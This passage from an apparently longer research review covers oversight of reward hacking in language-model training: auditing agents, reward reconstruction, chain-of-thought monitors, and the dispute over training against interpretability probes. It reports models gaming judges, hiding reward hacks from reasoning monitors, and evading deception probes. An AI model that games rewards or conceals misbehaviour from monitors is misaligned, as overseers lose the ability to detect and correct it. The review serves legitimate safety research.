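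A third approach has software look for the problem first. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but the distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person just wasn't thinking about it. The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations:

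variance = sum of (value in each demonstration − average value)² / (number of demonstrations − 1)

It compares this with the variance expected when someone is controlling the feature and when they aren't. The robot says that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In tests with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or watching the robot.

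The study measured teaching rather than error detection, and the software had already found the gap for the participants. It still suggests a practical use for named terms, since directing people to one doubtful feature is probably less tiring than giving them a full list. But the robot can ask only about features in its list, so it can't name the laptop as a source of doubt if nobody has included it.

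### Asking an AI when hacking began

AI auditors can read far more responses than people can. Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It receives the prompts, responses, rubric and total scores, but not the breakdown of each total. It compares responses from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, and measures how often the shortcut appears at different training steps to narrow down when it became common.

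They tested the agent on the six training runs in which their planted biases had led to hacking. The version based on Qwen3.5-plus produced these estimates:

| Prompts | Planted feature | Actual onset | Agent's estimate | Agent's name for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 482 | meta-commentary framing |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 132 | verbosity and "empower" spam |
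| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 383 | format template |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 86 | length inflation |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 75 | meta-commentary padding |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 454 | self-praise framing |

The average error was 20 steps, and most of it came from the layout run, where the habit spread gradually. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had average errors of 33 to 70 steps, depending on which model it used. Two simpler monitors read a fixed sample of the policy's reasoning and answers. Both missed three of the six runs, even though one could see the total scores.

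The agent was better at identifying when the problems arose than what they were. In the HealthBench run with certain words, it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence but called the problem "length inflation". An overseer who acted on that label might add a length penalty and leave the actual shortcut in place.

All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure the agent's false-alarm rate. An agent that reported hacking in every training log would also have detected all six. The two runs in which the planted bias never took hold would have been natural controls, but Wang and colleagues don't report testing the agent on them.

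The test also can't show whether a breakdown of the reward would have helped. Giving the agent a term called "praises itself" would have made the job almost trivial. A fair test would show the agent the verdict on each rubric criterion but hide the planted bonus.

### Checking a recovered description

Some methods recover a readable reward from a trained model's behavior. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) mix one response from a trained model with four from the same model before training, for each prompt. They train a network to score the trained model's response highest, and treat this score as an estimate of the reward behind the change in behavior. A sparse autoencoder then divides the score into features, and GPT-4o describes those linked to hacking.

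To find those features, the method uses examples of known hacking:

hacking index = (average contribution in hacked examples − usual average contribution) / usual standard deviation

If a feature usually adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds 0.5 in hacked examples, its index is 4, the number of standard deviations between the two. The researchers flag features with an index above 2 that also raise the reward in hacked examples. In three settings, including one where a model had learned to write too much, the flagged features separated hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward.

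Beigi and colleagues also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to the original trained models' responses 46% to 49% of the time, so their quality was similar. A reconstructed reward can therefore reproduce the behavior, but different rewards can produce the same behavior, as with the CoinRun agent that ran right. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it is supposed to find, which an overseer facing an unfamiliar problem wouldn't have. The researchers didn't test whether the labeled features helped human auditors.

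In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained language models on rewards that contradicted the stated task, an approach that doesn't need examples labeled as hacking. For instance, they rewarded responses that exceeded a word limit and code that passed some tests but not all. The models often reasoned about the stated task and then broke its rules in their answers. A monitor that read only the prompt, the intended goal and the reasoning caught just 18% of the hacked responses.

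The researchers then gave another language model a sample of responses and their rewards and asked for eight descriptions of what the reward favored. They put each description in the prompt of a model not trained on the task and kept the one that raised that model's reward most. For the word-limit task, one correct description was that responses earned high rewards by exceeding the limit of 1,351 words.

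Telling a fresh model to follow a description of the reward, then measuring its average reward, is a more demanding test than asking whether the description sounds plausible, because the description has to predict what happens when a model does something new. Suppose the highest-scoring responses are long and full of bullet points. "The reward favors bullet points" and "the reward favors long answers" both fit those responses. If telling a fresh model to use bullet points raises its average reward from 0.10 to 0.12, while telling it to write at length raises it to 0.90, the second description is much more useful. The feature labels in SARM and *IR³* come from summarizing examples, and a summary can be wrong without anyone noticing.

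A description could still pass the test by naming something that merely accompanies the rewarded behavior. For example, telling a model to cover 20 topics would also make its answers longer. Yan and Hewitt saw something similar when they gave an untrained model reasoning from two trained models, one set listing many topics to cover and the other openly stating the goal of exceeding the word limit. Both made the untrained model break the limit about equally often. The test also shows what the reward favors, which may differ from what the policy has learned to pursue.

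Finally, they retrained the models from the start, with the chosen description in the prompt for half of the responses. The new models often stated the flawed goal in their reasoning, and the monitor's hit rate rose from 18% to 85%, but false alarms also rose. In one task, human raters had found two responses equally good, and the correct reward favored equal scores. That reward was described as aiming for a tie regardless of quality, which made correctly trained models look suspicious to the monitor.

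This is probably the closest to a before-and-after test with an AI overseer. But retraining changed the policies as well as their reasoning, and in one case the share of hacked responses fell from 100% to 45%. The monitor never saw the description, so the result doesn't show whether giving an overseer a readable account of the reward would have helped on its own.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with a set of policies, half of them with one planted fault each. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models with hidden behaviors show that planting faults on this scale is practical. The faults should include:

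- a weight that is too small or has the wrong sign;
- a scorer that credits something other than what its name says;
- a rubric that leaves out an important quality;
- a correct reward whose policy learned a different goal.

Scorer faults need particular care because good records can make a wrong score look well supported. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) store the attributes and rules behind each preference label so that anyone can recompute it, but they note that someone still has to check whether the attributes are correct.

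Every auditor would see the same prompts and responses. One group would also see the total reward, a second would see the named terms with their scores and weights, and a third would see the same breakdown with the names replaced by G1, G2 and so on. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether any benefit came from the names or just from having several numbers. All three groups would audit the same policies, so differences in training quality couldn't affect the comparison.

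Developers would also want to know whether to choose a legible reward at all. To find out, researchers would need to train more policies on an opaque reward that predicts people's preferences equally well. They would plant equivalent faults where possible, for example by corrupting the same share of the training data, and report separately how good the resulting policies were.

The auditors shouldn't know which policies have faults or how many there are. The people grading their reports shouldn't know which display each auditor saw. A report should count as a full success only if it identifies the right fault, because Wang and colleagues' agent often found the right time but gave the wrong explanation. Some auditors should also have another job, such as improving the policy's performance. People who know they are in a fault-finding study will probably look harder for faults than the designers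 of the driving rewards did, since those designers were trying to make cars drive.

Named terms could help auditors catch more errors but also lead them to raise more false alarms. Suppose auditors who see named terms flag 70% of faulty policies and 30% of sound ones, while those who see only the total reward flag 50% and 10%. If only 10 in every 1,000 policies are faulty, the first group would catch 7 of them and raise 297 false alarms, and the second would catch 5 and raise 99. Whether two more catches justify 198 more false alarms to investigate depends on how bad the faults are and how long each investigation takes.

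The experiment could be moderate in size. Each group would need to make about 90 independent judgments of faulty policies to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 50% and 70%. It would need more if each auditor judged many policies, because one auditor's judgments wouldn't be fully independent. Comparing the groups on each type of fault would take about 90 judgments per type from each group. The extra judgments would be worthwhile because named terms could help auditors much more with faulty weights but not at all with policies that had learned the wrong goal, and an average wouldn't show that difference.

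## Using a named measure as the reward or keeping it as a check

A developer with a good measure of sycophancy can add it to the reward, which should make a chatbot less sycophantic. Or they can keep it out of training and use it afterwards to check whether the chatbot flatters people. Using one measure for both purposes is risky, because training reinforces whatever improves the score, including responses that are scored incorrectly.

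Most rewards already contain several measures that partly track what people want, so developers are choosing which ones to hold back as checks. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that this choice affects both the cost of retraining and how well developers can later measure alignment (how closely a system's goals match what people intend). A held-back measure stays more trustworthy, but if a policy fails the check, developers may have to train another.

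### Why the same score means less after training

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses the example of looking for a French speaker. If someone asks strangers to translate a phrase into French, the first person who succeeds probably speaks the language. But suppose a poster promises £1 million to the first person to ask for it in French. The first passer-by will get a translation from ChatGPT and collect the money. The test is the same, but passing it is now only weak evidence that someone speaks French.

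Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth:

odds that a policy is sound after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that a sound policy passes / chance that a faulty policy passes)

Suppose half of a developer's policies are sound, and a test passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. A policy that passes is then 90% likely to be sound. The developer then trains on the test's score, and now 95% of sound policies pass, but so do 80% of faulty ones. If training fixed no faults, a policy that passes is only 54% likely to be sound. If training raised the share of sound policies from 50% to 80%, a policy that passes is 83% likely to be sound. In that case training was probably worthwhile, even though a pass gives less assurance than before. The developer can't tell from the test scores alone which of these happened.

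Holding a test back doesn't help much if sound policies are very rare or the test is poor. If 1% of policies are sound and they are only twice as likely to pass as faulty ones, a pass raises the chance that a policy is sound to about 2%.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a team trained the small language model Qwen3-4B to answer questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. At around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the answers judged correct contained the reference answer, so the true accuracy was probably still around 6%. The model had learned a style of answer that the judge accepted even on new questions. Developers therefore need to keep a scorer out of training, as well as a set of questions. The jump happened with only one of the combinations of model and rewards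 that the team tried, and the others looked normal.

An overseer who sees a high pass rate also needs to know the test's *sensitivity*, the share of faults it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97% pass rate means different things at a sensitivity of 60% and at 99%. With no false alarms, 5% of responses would be faulty at 60% sensitivity and about 3% at 99%. If training on the test had cut its sensitivity to 10%, the same pass rate would mean that 30% of responses were faulty.

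### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. Of the shortcuts the model took, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

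Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, drew attention to further details in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the change would look like this:

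| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

An overseer who tracked hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the model was hacking more. Even counting the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have suggested a drop in hacking of about 10%, while unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled.

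A drop in open discussion could have had other causes, such as the model writing less about everything as it became more skilled. Google looked at a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the scoring. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The figures don't show whether the penalty also prevented some hacks.

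This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But it shows that a readable signal can improve either because the policy behaves better or because the signal no longer reflects the policy's behavior. Google could tell which had happened because it had evidence from the solutions as well as the reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

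### The dispute over training on interpretability

Developers can also penalize what a probe finds in a model's activations. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability (methods for reading what happens inside a model) "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need interpretability to detect misbehavior. Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with them about ordinary language models.

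Goodfire, the company that trained a chatbot to correct its invented facts, challenged this rule in early 2026. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, co-founder Thomas McGrath argues that developers now work mostly by guesswork. They train a model, test it, change something and train again, and the tests may miss what matters. McGrath wants them to see what a model is learning from each example and choose which of those lessons it learns, an approach the company calls "intentional design".

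A model trained on math problems solved in a pirate's voice gets better at math and also starts talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can break the training update into named features, so a developer could in principle keep the math and leave out the pirate talk. McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire is looking for methods that work with the training process instead, and McGrath reports that some have held up so far. The company's main public evidence is Prasad and colleagues' work on invented facts.

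McGrath concedes that the named parts of a model can change their meaning during training, so tools for reading them may become inaccurate. McGrath also takes seriously the objection that developers can't train on interpretability and still rely on it as an independent test, and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. McGrath calls this approach hypothetical and says it would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model. The two sets of tools might also fail together if they share an assumption about how models represent concepts.

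In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the research but not its immediate use. Nanda argues that every training signal is a stand-in for what developers want, and that they already train on behavior despite its flaws. Internals might help with goals that are hard to specify from behavior alone, such as acting well for the right reasons and not because someone is watching. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is a reliable test yet, because Nanda trusts no existing lie detector. If that is right, critics of training on internals are protecting a test that developers don't fully have.

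Some critics who replied to Nanda accepted that all training signals are imperfect, but said it was important to keep a detector that isn't used in training. A developer who trains on behavior can still check the written reasoning and then the internals, while one who trains on the internals may have nothing else to check. One critic also expected AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody had already shown that it teaches models to hide misbehavior, in which case developers could lose a good test before anyone noticed.

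Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, and others may still work when one fails. The dispute probably depends mainly on whether the tools fail for different reasons. If they do, developers can train on some and still rely on the others, but if they mostly fail together, the critics' rule is sensible. Nanda's case for finding out with experiments seems strong either way, since researchers can run them on small models that nobody depends on.

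*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of the evidence, argues that probe penalties are safer than penalties on written reasoning. Developers can hold back probes that were trained on other data or that read other layers of the network, or train new ones afterwards. But if a model stops writing down its reasons, every monitor that reads only the reasoning will miss them. If the review is right, Google's result is a stronger warning about written reasoning than about probes.

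### Byrnes's conditions

Byrnes wants some rewards to depend on internals because of a problem with rewards that depend only on visible behavior. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that punishing an AI for lying looks the same, from inside training, as punishing it for getting caught. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentive. Breaking a safety rule raises the expected reward when

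extra reward from the violation > chance of detection × penalty.

If a violation gains a policy 10 points and detection carries a 50-point penalty, a 15% chance of detection leaves an expected gain of 2.5 points. Raising the chance to 30% turns this into an expected loss of 5 points. But more training can make the policy better at avoiding detection, which would make violations worthwhile again. Baum concludes that improving the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem.

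Byrnes bases his alternative on human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the brain's reward system responds to people's beliefs as well as their surroundings, and thinks that future AI systems with brain-like learning might work similarly.

The main condition is that the reward may change the system's desires but must not directly change the beliefs that the interpretability tool reads. For example, a person can come to dislike the thought of a friend suffering and still be able to believe it is happening. Byrnes says the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately, but language models do not. Byrnes would accept this kind of training for language models only if interpretability tools could detect every bad thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely.

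On February 13, 2026, Byrnes added a correction that weakens the argument. Separating beliefs from desires would stop the reward from directly creating a deceptive plan, but if the system happened on one that the tool missed, the reward could still reinforce it.

Byrnes has also considered limiting how far the reward may change the system's desires. Without a limit, training can fit those desires to the reward's errors as well as its intended meaning. But if developers stop the process early, the result may depend on the order of the system's experiences, and the system still has to work out how its goals apply to new situations. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved these problems. The whole proposal is for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, so there is no experimental evidence that it works, and Byrnes presents it only as a research direction that isn't obviously doomed.

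### Freezing the scorer

Developers who want to train on a measure and still trust it could start by freezing the scorer, so that training the policy can't change it and the same text always gets the same score. They can trust those scores only if the scorer stays accurate on the new kinds of text that the policy learns to write.

The evidence is mixed on whether a fixed measure stays accurate during training. Prasad and colleagues' reward probes, which read a frozen copy of the model, worked about as well after training as before. But the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment was also a fixed model, and its share of wrong credits still rose during training.

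The difference may depend on how easily a policy can earn a high score honestly. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* suggests that a chatbot can easily learn to state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance. In experiments, policies hid behavior from probes more readily when they were rewarded for the behavior the probe was supposed to detect. Nanda similarly argues that training tends to take the easiest route, so fooling the measure has to be harder than doing the task properly.

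In *Steering RL Training*, which the review also discusses, researchers gave a language model programming problems and a way to cheat on them. A penalty from a probe eliminated cheating in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. They also saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs. So an imperfect probe can be a useful training signal, but a low probe score after training doesn't prove that the policy is honest.

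### Holding back a second scorer

The review's central rule, which it credits to the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is to reserve for validation some measures that are uncorrelated with those used in training. A second scorer is useful only if it catches what the training scorer misses. Suppose the training scorer misses 20 of 100 bad responses and the second misses 10. The second will catch 18 of the 20 that the first missed if their mistakes are independent, but only 10 if all its mistakes are among those 20. Such overlap matters more after training, because the bad responses that remain will tend to be ones the training scorer misses.

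Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel shows that a second set of judges can expose false progress, as do Google's checks on the model's solutions. But a scorer can become inaccurate even when it is kept out of training. The review describes experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which ordinary training, with no penalty from a probe, taught a model to cheat on programming tasks. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on examples of the cheating still scored 1.00, so the cheating was still detectable, but the old probes no longer detected it reliably.

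Developers can also make a held-back test less reliable by using it too often. If a test wrongly passes 10% of faulty policies, and a developer tests 20 faulty policies with independent results, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Repeated testing exerts much weaker selection pressure than training directly on the test's score, but a developer who reports a pass should also report how many policies failed first.

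*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes another safeguard: evaluating the model as it was before any training on interpretability. Developers would have to finish training its capabilities first, since later training could bring bad behavior back in a form that is harder to detect. This prevents the interpretability training from affecting the test, but it assumes that the newer model is no worse than the older one in ways nobody has tested.

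### Asking people to relabel

People could also label fresh responses at intervals during training. This would show when a scorer had become less accurate on the policy's latest output, if the people could recognize the faults in the responses and saw enough recent examples. A pharmacist can spot a missing warning about side effects, but few people could check every step of a long proof or tell whether a model had deliberately done poor work.

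Developers can use the new labels to check the scorer or to retrain it. There seems to be no direct evidence on regular relabeling by people. The closest evidence comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who periodically retrained their probes on the model as it changed. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, this made little difference to how often training produced honest policies.

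Nanda worries that repeatedly retraining a probe and training against it would push the model toward representations that no probe can easily read. If the probe stays frozen during training, developers can probably still train a new one afterward and use it as a check. Until experiments settle this, keeping at least some of the new human labels only for checking seems safer than feeding them all back into the reward.

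What the labelers look at also matters. In Google's run, people who read only the model's reasoning would have missed more than a third of the hacks by the end of training, but they might have found them by inspecting the solutions.
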